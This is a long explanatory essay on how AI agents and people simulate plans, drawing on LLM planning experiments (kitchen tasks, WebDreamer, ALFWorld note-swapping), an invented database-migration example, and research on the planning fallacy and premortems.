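| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

Predicting each step reduced the total number of failures for every model, while reviewing the finished plan led to slightly worse results for three of them. With prediction, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans, compared with 35 after a review and 13 with no check. In one of its original plans, the cook handled raw bacon and then bread with unwashed hands, and left the stove on at the end. When GPT-5.4 predicted each step, its plan had the cook handle the bread and cheese before the bacon and turn off the stove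 before serving.

Llama and Qwen gained little, and nearly all their plans still contained an error whichever check they used. Lu and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't criticise their own plans reliably. Another possible reason is that both models ran with thinking mode off and were told to produce a numbered list of actions, which left them little room to write out the predictions.

The large improvements for GPT-5.4 and Claude have a similar complication. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort without a check and at high effort when it predicted each step, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only for the prediction runs. Their latent failures fell by about 70 per cent, but it is unclear how much of this came from the method and how much from the extra thinking. For the other four models, whose settings stayed the same, latent failures fell by 16 to 26 per cent. The size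 of the GPT-5.4 result is also uncertain because the paper's main results imply 2.05 fewer failures per plan, while its significance test gives an average reduction of 1.48.

A designer worried about permanent damage may do better to compare irreversible failures than overall totals. Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 14 contained an irreversible failure whether the model reviewed the finished plan or predicted each step. For Claude, the number was 16 with either method. Prediction did much better than review mainly on immediate failures, which a validator could catch anyway. A single review of the finished plan with a good checklist did just as well on irreversible failures, apparently without the extra reasoning effort.

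### What the prediction has to include

Lu and colleagues also tested each half of their method separately on GPT-5.4. One half tracked the state of the kitchen, and the other checked for hazards. They also tested ReAct, in which the model acts one step at a time and reads each result, as most agents do.

| GPT-5.4, failures per plan | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible (part of latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
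| No check | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Tracking the state only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Asking about hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Feedback after each action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 |

Tracking the state cut immediate failures by more than half but left latent failures unchanged. A model can correctly record where the cutting board and knife are without recording that the board has touched raw chicken. Asking about hazards halved the latent failures and hardly affected the immediate ones. Combining the two worked best, probably because a model can answer a question about contamination only if it has recorded what each object has touched.

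The hazard questions helped the models a good deal because they mentioned raw meat on cutting boards, unwashed fruit and uncooked eggs, which are the kinds of hazard the simulator counts. Showing GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures, without any step-by-step prediction, reduced such failures from 1.11 to 0.64 per plan. The experiment therefore shows that a model can avoid a known type of hazard when someone reminds it to look, but not that it will think of hazards nobody has listed.

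Feedback after each action almost eliminated immediate failures, because the simulator rejected forbidden actions and the model could try something else. But latent failures, which the feedback did not reveal, rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra actions the model took while replanning, each of which was another chance to spread contamination or leave something on. Only 10 of the 100 plans were free of error, compared with 13 without feedback.

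An agent that learns from results as they come in is therefore safer than one that plans without them, but only for mistakes that produce an error message. It can fix every error it meets and still leave latent failures behind.

### The customer table, state by state

For the database migration from the first section, the method produces a table with one row for each state. Two more invented details make the example realistic. Staff edit customer records through the billing program, which saves changes to whichever database table it is using. A nightly report on overdue accounts also reads the old database table, as the monthly refund program does.

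| State | Old table | New table | Billing program | Nightly report | Refund program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40,000 records, current | Does not exist | Uses old table | Reads old table | Reads old table |
| After step 1, create | Same | Empty | Uses old table | Reads old table | Reads old table |
| After step 2, copy | Same | 40,000 records, current | Uses old table | Reads old table | Reads old table |
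| A clerk edits a record | Current | One record out of date | Uses old table | Reads old table | Reads old table |
| After step 3, switch | No longer updated | In use, still missing the edit | Uses new table | Runs on ageing data | Reads old table |
| After step 4, delete | Gone | In use, still missing the edit | Uses new table | Fails that night | Fails at the end of the month |

The table shows three faults, only one of which begins with the delete command. From step 3 onwards, the nightly report still runs without an error, but its figures get further out of date each day. The firm can reverse this latent failure by pointing the report at the new table and running it again. Losing the clerk's edit is worse. If the clerk corrected a customer's bank details between the copy and the switch, the correction exists only in the old table, and step 4 destroys it. Counting the records wouldn't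 reveal the missing correction, because both tables would still hold 40,000.

Deleting the old table causes the third fault, because the report and the refund program still use it. The agent can repair the plan by blocking edits from the start of the copy until after the switch, and moving the report and the refund program to the new table before step 4.

This depends on having the right columns. The agent's plan mentions only the two tables and the billing program. A table with columns for only those three might still reveal the lost edit, but it could not reveal the other two faults, however carefully the agent filled it in. The agent would be like the model in the kitchen experiment that tracked the state but missed the hazards.

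To answer the hazard question for a database, "What else uses this table?", a model has to search the firm's code and its list of scheduled jobs, because more thinking won't supply the answer. It could also search the database's log of past queries, but a log covering only the last week would probably show the nightly report and miss the monthly refund program. An agent new to the firm has to look up the few parts that matter, which an expert would pick from years of experience.

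### How long a simulation should be

Working memory limits people to simulating about six steps. An agent doesn't have this limit in the same form because it can write down every state and reread it. The kitchen plans were more than four times as long as that limit and involved ten times as many objects as Klein's three moving parts, yet GPT-5.4 got more than half of them right when it predicted each step. So there is little reason to stop an agent's simulation at six steps. But Lu and colleagues don't report results by plan length, so their study doesn't show how quickly performance falls as plans get longer.

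Agents probably have a different limit, which comes from small errors adding up. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict how text environments change, some trained models predict a single step with about 99 per cent accuracy in structured environments. Suppose a model keeps up that accuracy at every step, as long as its earlier predictions were correct. The chance that a whole run of *n* steps is correct is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

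| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 78% | 37% |
| 95% | 74% | 28% | Under 1% |

The table is a rough guide, because some steps are much harder to predict than others and many errors don't affect whether the plan works. An agent in an unfamiliar company database may also predict far less accurately than a model trained on the environment it predicts. But the table shows why accuracy that seems excellent for one step may not be enough for a long plan.

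The way an agent writes down its predictions may also matter. Li and colleagues report that on web tasks, short descriptions of what an action changed were about as useful as predictions of the whole page when the agent looked only a few steps ahead, but they got worse faster than the other formats as it looked further. An agent with a long plan may therefore do better to rewrite the full table of states from time to time than to keep adding to a list of changes, though nobody seems to have tested this on plans like the migration.

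A simpler remedy is to shorten the simulation by replacing predictions with facts. Steps 1 and 2 of the migration are easy to undo, so the agent can carry them out, inspect both tables, and start a new simulation from what it finds. It then has only two commands left to predict.

The simulation still has to continue past the last command to catch latent failures. The kitchen simulator checks the kitchen after the cook serves the meal. For the migration, the last row of the table should cover the end of the month, when the refund program next runs.

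## Why an imagined outcome misleads the one who imagined it

A table of states is only as reliable as the predictions in it, and the planner usually makes those predictions. People tend to find their own plans more convincing after imagining them working. Language models have a related weakness. In a 2026 experiment, predicting the results of actions barely helped them choose what to do, but seeing the true results helped considerably.

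### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily a mental simulation produces it. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) named this shortcut in *The Simulation Heuristic*. For example, to guess whether two friends will get on, a person pictures their first meeting. If a quarrel comes to mind easily, it seems likely.

Kahneman and Tversky's experiments showed that people find some changes to a story much easier to imagine than others. In one story, a man named Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. About 60 students read that Jones had taken an unusual route home, and about as many read that he had left work unusually early. Both groups then completed the sentence "If only...". When the route was unusual, 33 students changed it, compared with 8 when it was his normal one. When the departure time was unusual, 16 changed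 it, compared with 2 when it was normal. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner. The students mostly replaced something unusual with something normal, a kind of change that the researchers compared to skiing downhill.

This habit is a problem for planners, because plans fail when something unusual happens. It is sensible to expect each step to go normally, but the small risks add up, as small prediction errors do in a long simulation. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people judge a scenario by its weakest link and pay too little attention to how many links it has. They also expected people to underestimate slow changes compared with dramatic ones. In the customer-table migration, a planner would probably think of the copy crashing before thinking of a nightly report whose figures get a little older every day. These were hypotheses,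 because the experiments were about past accidents, not plans.

Psychologists had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, perhaps because the explanation supplies causes. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, argued that making the event easier to imagine may be enough. In his first experiment, with 97 students, those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues asked people to imagine either winning a contest or being arrested. People who imagined winning then thought they were more likely to win, and people who imagined being arrested thought they were more likely to be arrested, which wishful thinking can't explain.

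### Late forecasts from plans in which nothing goes wrong

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on it with university students.

In the first study, 37 students were finishing their honours theses. The researchers could record completion dates for 33 of them, who had expected to need 34 more days on average but took 55. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

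Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. In the terms used for agents' estimates, the forecasts were badly biased but ranked the students fairly well.

The second experiment covered ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic work, students were 74 per cent sure on average that they would finish by their predicted time, and 37 per cent did. Telling students in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they probably weren't just trying to look good. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

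Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 per cent were about problems that might come up, and 1 per cent were about problems in the past. This fits the idea that people forecast by imagining success. But students who mentioned the past were not significantly more accurate, and so few mentioned it that the comparison is weak evidence.

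The fourth experiment tried to correct the bias. In it, 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial of about an hour by a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual habits, and described how they might finish that late.

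| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past did little by itself, even though students had just reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. Applying the past to the present task removed the bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. It is also unclear which part of the exercise helped, since the students who applied their own records had also imagined a pessimistic scenario.

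Part of the difficulty may be how people explain past delays. In the third experiment, students attributed their own late work to more temporary and specific causes than a friend's late work. A student who blames last month's delay on a visit from relatives has no reason to expect a delay this month. In the last experiment, other students predicted when someone else would finish the tutorial. They referred to that person's record far more often than the people doing the work referred to their own. They overestimated the time by 1.7 days on average, while the people doing the work underestimated it by 1.3 days.

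### Explaining away one sign at a time

A person can protect a simulation from contrary evidence in much the same way while the plan is under way. Klein counts this among the ways mental simulation fails. Someone with a coherent story about what is happening finds an innocent explanation for each fact that doesn't fit as it comes up, and carries on.

Explaining away a single fact that doesn't fit is often right, because real situations are full of stray signals. The decision researcher Marvin Cohen argued that the mistake is to keep doing this after the exceptions have piled up. A person who doesn't keep count may not notice how many times they have changed the story to fit.

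An invented continuation of the migration shows how this could happen to an agent. The agent expects 40,000 records in the new table and finds 39,200, so it assumes the copy dropped duplicates. It finds the old table's name in an unfamiliar script and assumes the script is no longer in use. The database log shows that something read the old table last month, and the agent assumes it was an analyst's one-off query. Each explanation is plausible, but if each has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 51 per cent.

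The best-known example from real operations is disputed. The US Navy's inquiry into the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner concluded that the crew of the *Vincennes* became convinced they were facing a fighter after a brief report of a military identification signal. It also concluded that a crew member then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. In a response that Collins quotes in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, Klein acknowledged that this account seemed to fit his own warning that a simulation can lead people down a "garden path", but he objected that trained crews are not supposed to distort unambiguous data. His objection distinguishes finding an innocent reason for an ambiguous sign, which is easy and common, from misreading a clear one, which needs some further explanation.

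An agent's harness could do the counting that people neglect by making the agent record each unexpected result with its explanation. It could also block irreversible commands until the agent has tested those explanations. For example, a single query would show whether the 800 missing records were duplicates.

### An experiment that swapped the predictions

In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues introduced WebDreamer, which made imagining outcomes a standard method for web agents. Before each action, a language model predicts the outcome of every candidate action, and a scorer ranks the candidates by those predictions. On one set of web tasks, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 37 per cent of the time with WebDreamer, up from 26 per cent when it acted directly.

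The supporting tests don't show whether this gain comes from the model's knowledge of how websites behave or from having more text about each candidate. They compared an agent that had predictions with one that had none, and removing a prediction also removes that text. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two explanations by keeping the method fixed and swapping only the text.

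They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects, heats, cools or cleans them, and puts them somewhere. Their planner works in three steps:

1. It takes a set of candidate actions and attaches a short note to each.
2. A scorer reads the task, the recent history, one candidate and its note, and rates the candidate from 1 to 9.
3. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest rating.

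The same language model wrote the predictions and did the scoring. The researchers tested three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion.

The first test covered 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate moves. One was the best move according to a conventional planning program that knew where every object was. Two others were possible, and the last was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. Random choice would be right about 26 per cent of the time.

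| Note attached to each candidate | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's predictions, shuffled among candidates | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
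| The true result with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Notes giving the true results raised the models' accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Notes giving the models' own predictions changed it by about one point at most, no more than filler did. Shuffled and reversed notes clearly lowered accuracy, so the models were using what they read, but their own predictions contained almost nothing that helped.

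### The move that led nowhere

One of Llama's decisions shows how a prediction can mislead. The task was to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there, so the best move was to take it. Without notes, Llama rated taking the CD 7.34 and going to the garbage can 6.82.

Going to the garbage can was useless because the agent was already there, and the game would have returned "Nothing happens." But Llama predicted that the agent would arrive and see the CD. The useless move's score rose to 7.47 when this prediction was attached, overtaking the right move, and fell to 5.04 when the true result was attached instead.

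Llama predicted the action's intended effect instead of its actual effect. It made the same mistake with every redundant move of this kind, and it predicted success for 86 per cent of all impossible actions. This resembles the simulation heuristic because a vivid success made the action look better, but the cause may be different. A model's training text probably describes many more actions that work than actions that do nothing.

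Qwen and Gemma predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, yet their predictions didn't help either. They mostly predicted failure for actions that their scorers already rated lowest. They correctly predicted failure for more than 80 per cent of the impossible actions that the scorer had ranked last, but for 62 per cent of the others, where a warning would have been useful.

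Predictions helped when they came from a model with more knowledge. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points but did not help Gemma, and Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

The true results helped most in the 572 decisions where the best move was to visit or open something new, because a model can't work out from memory what is in a drawer it hasn't opened. In those decisions, the true results raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3 and +2.

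### Why whole games turned out differently

Chen and Chen then had Qwen and Gemma play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps. This time the agents proposed their own candidates.

| Method | Qwen: games won | Qwen: average steps | Gemma: games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, without scoring | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Scores candidates without notes | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
| Notes state the action's purpose | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
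| Notes recall earlier observations | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| Notes give the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
| The same predictions, shuffled | 76.1% | 20.8 | Not tested |
| Notes give the true result | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Here, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, about as high as with the true results, even though the predictions were still unreliable. When Qwen went to a new place after predicting that it would find the object it needed there, it was wrong about two thirds of the time.

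The recall notes, which contained no predictions, suggest why inaccurate predictions could still help. If a candidate involved going somewhere or opening something, the note gave what the agent had last seen there, or said that it had not been there yet. Qwen gained 6 of the 9 extra points from these notes.

Chen and Chen conclude that a self-simulation restates what the agent already believes. In the single decisions, the agent had little history to search, and the scorer was already using it. Over a whole game the history grows, and a bare command such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't mention that shelf 3 was empty. A note puts that fact next to the choice it affects, and can add general knowledge about where things are usually kept. Qwen's guesses about an object's location were right 32 per cent of the time, while its first visits without notes were right 16 per cent of the time.

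In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and lost. When it had its own predictions, it tried an armchair, a sofa and some other likely places, found a watch in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps. Of the places where it had predicted a watch, only a dresser held one, and Qwen never went there.

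This reading fits the results well, but the recall notes may have done more than restate what the model already had. The scorer received only the last ten steps of the game, so its input probably no longer included the first visits to the shelves by the time the model returned to them. If the recall notes drew on the whole game, as their description suggests, they restored the missing facts. The model's own predictions couldn't do that, because they came from the same ten steps, so the two kinds of note may have helped for partly different reasons.

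Adding predictions to the scoring also helped Gemma, by 6 points over scoring without notes, but Gemma did at least as well when it acted without scoring. The predictions only made up for the harm the scoring had done. Qwen's gain of 9 points amounts to 12 games, from a single run of the experiment on one kind of household task.

### Why prediction helped in the kitchen

In the kitchen experiment by Lu and colleagues, predicting each step made plans much better, which seems to contradict the finding on single decisions. Some of the difference probably arises because the kitchen models could work out from their prompt that a board had touched raw chicken, whereas in ALFWorld the models often needed to know what was inside a closed cupboard.

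The tasks also differed. The kitchen models had to track every change themselves and could rewrite a faulty action, while the ALFWorld models chose each move from a fixed list and received its true result.

Putting known facts next to the action they affect could also explain much of the kitchen result, particularly since reminders about hazards helped considerably on their own. But "restating beliefs" is too narrow a description of what the stronger models did there. A model that tracks a cutting board through ten actions and concludes that the salad is unsafe has used facts it already had to infer a consequence it may not have represented before.

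The two studies together suggest, as a rough rule, that self-simulation can help when the agent has the facts it needs but has not connected them, but can't supply facts the agent lacks. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and amounts of reasoning all differed. A stricter test would repeat the kitchen experiment with Chen and Chen's substitute notes. If recalled facts worked as well as full predictions, the prediction itself would add little.

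### What to give the agent instead

A designer might first have the agent list an action's preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to work. When Chen and Chen added this step, the share of impossible actions that Llama predicted would succeed fell from 86 to 32 per cent, and Gemma's fell from 27 to 3. But Qwen's choices improved by only 1.3 points, and the other two models' choices didn't improve at all. Llama also began to predict failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. Correcting the same predictions with facts from the game raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

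So a list of preconditions is mainly useful if it is checked against something other than the model's opinion. For step 4 of the migration, the agent might write that the old table exists, that the new one contains every record and edit, and that no program still reads the old one. A validator can confirm the first, and a query comparing the two tables can confirm the second. Confirming the third requires searching the firm's code and scheduled jobs.

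Recall notes are easy to add, because ordinary code can produce them from the agent's log. Just before the delete command, the harness could show the agent that it searched the billing program's code at step 12, found the nightly report at step 15, and has not opened the list of scheduled jobs. The last item matters most, since a gap in a search is easy to forget. In the single decisions, however, the notes helped none of the three models and lowered Llama's score by 3.4 points.

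This kind of recall differs from what Buehler and colleagues asked their students to do, which was to apply their own record on similar tasks. An agent could also do that if the firm kept a history of its migrations. If 4 of the last 20 had broken another program, the agent should start from a risk of about 20 per cent, even if it predicts that the current plan will run smoothly. As with the students, this would probably improve calibration but not discrimination.

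A prediction can also hide the agent's ignorance of the present state. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver changing lanes without checking the blind spot. A simulator may produce several futures in which the lane is clear, and the driver pulls out into another car. The researchers built a separate program that tracks where objects could still be, which agents could query before acting. When asked where a mug might be, for example, it lists the places not yet ruled out. Agents with access to this program did better in text games where they couldn't see everything. But the researchers wrote its rules by hand for each game, and a firm's systems don't come with such rules. Training a simulator is no easier for a one-off job. Li and colleagues describe a project that recorded 40,000 to 70,000 runs for each of five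 text environments, and few firms have records of even a hundred migrations.

Where possible, the agent should therefore observe an action's result instead of predicting it. It can't try the delete command on the real table, but it may be able to try it on a disposable copy of the firm's systems. Chen and Chen did something similar when they replayed a game to get the true result of each candidate.

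The delete command will report success in the copy too, so the agent also has to run the nightly report and the refund program there.

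## The premortem and what experiments with people show

In a premortem, planners use prospective hindsight to imagine that their plan has already failed. The method is popular with managers, but researchers have tested it much less than its reputation suggests. They have mostly measured what people thought or wrote during the exercise, and have seldom checked whether the plans went better as a result.

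### How to run a premortem

Klein described the method in a 2003 book and then in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A handout based on the book, the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, adds some practical details. Put together, the procedure has six steps:

1. The leader briefs the team until everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. In the book's version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a total, embarrassing disaster, but the ball is too cheap to show the cause.
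3. Each person spends about three minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure, including reasons that would normally seem impolite.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and someone records them where all can see.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying problems and arranges another meeting for the rest.
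6. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list again and looks for signs that one of the problems is developing.

A premortem meeting takes about an hour. In an ordinary review, people consider what might go wrong. Klein thinks they still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, and that this limits what they think of. In a premortem, they have already accepted that the plan failed and only have to explain why.

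Suppose the firm that wants to move its customer records holds a premortem with its database administrator, a developer and a clerk from the finance office. The administrator writes that the copy lost some records, and the developer writes that the billing program crashed. The clerk writes that customers complained about missing refunds, but knows nothing about database tables and can't say why refunds would stop. The administrator may never have heard of the monthly refund program, but can look up which table it uses once the clerk reads this reason out.

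This example is invented, but some evidence supports inviting people like the clerk. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that researchers who used premortems to look for cybersecurity risks found that people with no technical background could contribute readily.

Organisations have adapted the steps. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* describes the version used at the Savannah River Site, one of the nuclear facilities that EFCOG's member contractors run for the US Department of Energy. Risk managers there allow up to 20 minutes for the silent writing and invite "wild card" members from outside the project. Their briefing also covers the first period of operation after construction ends, because some design weaknesses only cause damage then. Dickinson suggests holding a second session halfway through a project, when teams are more willing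 to change how they work, but the evidence for this "midmortem" is feedback from 14 business students.

### Getting people to say what they know

A premortem changes a meeting in four ways at once. Participants treat the plan's failure as certain, consider only failure, write alone, and have permission to criticise. Any of these changes could help on its own, so someone who wants to copy the method has to work out which ones to keep.

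In Klein's own cases, the premortem mostly helps by making people feel free to speak up. One team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. They switched to it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. In another company, a senior executive wrote that the project had failed because the team had too little time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned any time limit during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

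In both cases, someone in the room already knew the important fact. The premortem may have helped them foresee something, or it may simply have prompted them to speak.

McDermott (2023) describes how strong the reluctance to criticise can be, even among people who study decisions. At a class on premortems in 2022, Klein gave the audience time to read the day's agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. In a premortem about twenty years earlier, McDermott had instead felt pressure to find a clever reason for the failure and so prove worthy of being there. The wish to look good to colleagues usually keeps people quiet, but in a premortem it gives them a motive to criticise.

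A premortem gives people less freedom to criticize a plan when their criticism could spread outside the group. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in a memo on premortems in government, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a policy. They also expect some participants to use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore run premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. This protects the people who speak, but leaves the group with no record to review a few months later.

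Writing alone has a separate advantage, because in a conversation the most talkative people tend to set the direction. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites an analysis of many earlier studies which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer different ideas than similar people brainstorming separately. But people can write before they talk without imagining that the plan has failed, so an experiment that compares a premortem with ordinary group discussion can't show that imagining failure made the difference.

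### How more reasons became correct reasons

Klein's article cites one piece of research, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), on how people explain events. According to Collins's summary in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

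Klein's article restated this as the finding that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins sets the two versions side by side with little comment, but the difference is large. Suppose someone considering what might go wrong with the migration lists ten reasons, of which two would really occur. Someone who takes the failure as certain might list thirteen, including the same two and no others that would occur. That result would fit the 1989 finding but contradict Klein's account of it.

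Others have since repeated the altered figure. EFCOG cites Klein's article for the claim that "studies" have shown an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks. The research behind that claim is a single paper on how many reasons people give, not how well they identify risks.

A longer list can still be useful, even if most of the extra reasons are wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which hospitality managers looked at a diagram of the ways a restaurant could get into trouble. They thought that causes missing from the diagram accounted for 7 per cent of the risk, when the correct figure was 54 per cent. Their error halved when they had to add two causes, and it disappeared when they had to add six. People who search for further causes seem to learn how incomplete their first list was. This gives planners a good reason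 to keep looking, but the experiment doesn't show where they should look.

### Why confidence falls

Experiments agree more on confidence than on anything else. A premortem makes people less sure that their plan will work. Researchers have compared it with exercises that keep only part of the method, which helps to narrow down the cause:

| Exercise | Takes the outcome as certain | Asks only about failure |
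|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Yes | Yes |
| Listing reasons against the plan | No | Yes |
| Listing reasons for and against | No | No |
| Imagining that the plan succeeded | Yes | No |

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. One group did a premortem. The other groups listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list did.

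Listing only cons worked about as well as listing both pros and cons, so thinking about the plan's strengths can't have mattered much. Assuming that the plan had failed made a bigger difference. But the premortem also starts from a disaster, while a student listing cons may be thinking of delays and inconvenience. To separate the effect of certainty from the effect of severity, researchers would need a group that imagined a certain but mild failure.

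Imagining that an outcome is certain has little effect if the outcome is good. Keysor and colleagues gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence in the plan than the other two groups, by a margin that psychologists would call large. Those who imagined success did not differ from those who did the unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups ended with similar confidence, but the sample was too small to show that the two versions are equally good. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the premortem led to better ideas, which goes beyond their results,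 since they measured only confidence and how well students felt they understood the plan.

It is less clear that a fall in confidence is a benefit. Carroll and others found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, so imagining a plan's failure should make failure seem more likely whether the plan is good or bad. All the students in the flu experiment judged the same plan, as did all those in the password experiment, so neither experiment could show whether a premortem lowers confidence more for a bad plan than for a good one. If it lowers confidence equally for both, it may improve calibration but not discrimination.

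Researchers could test whether a premortem helps people tell good plans from bad ones. They could give participants several plans whose results the researchers already know, half of them successful, and check whether a premortem widens the gap between participants' confidence in the plans that succeeded and their confidence in the plans that failed.

After students in the flu experiment proposed solutions to the problems they had found, confidence rose most in the premortem group, which had the most to regain because its confidence had fallen furthest. The recovery was justified if the solutions were good, but nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether they were.

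Thinking about why a judgment might be wrong can improve it without lowering confidence. *Managing Overconfidence* reports an experiment in which a company asked its managers whether a figure in its accounts would be above or below a certain amount. Managers who simply answered were 72 per cent sure on average and were right 54 per cent of the time. Others first had to give the main reason their answer might be wrong, and could then change it. They were 73 per cent sure on average and were right 62 per cent of the time. They were less overconfident because their answers were better. A planner should want this kind of improvement, and the managers achieved it by giving one counterargument, without having to imagine a disaster. However, a question with two possible answers is much simpler than a plan.

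### Whether the reasons are any good

Two experiments with working professionals assessed the reasons that participants produced. In *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds*, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tested 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Dickinson reports that auditors who used a premortem thought of more possible frauds, and of higher quality, than those who brainstormed.

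Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the more detailed test, described in *How to catch a black swan*. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry and divided them into teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or brainstorming. All the teams then received the same plan for fitting a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target rather than on contact. They had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

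A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method a team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams produced more good risks, and the panel rated their changes to the plan more highly.

The torpedo plan came from a real case in which the original planners had missed some serious and unlikely problems. The panel checked whether each team had thought of these problems, and the premortem teams found more of them. This is stronger evidence than a count of reasons or an expert's opinion of those reasons, because the problems had happened.

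The experiment's 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes only 17 to 25 teams, a small number for comparing two methods. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind the article, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which is a weaker claim than overall superiority. People doing a premortem write alone first, while brainstormers normally talk from the start, so the silent writing may explain some of the advantage. The scoring could also have missed useful but dull risks. "A monthly program still reads the old table" is plausible and important, but a panel might not call it creative.

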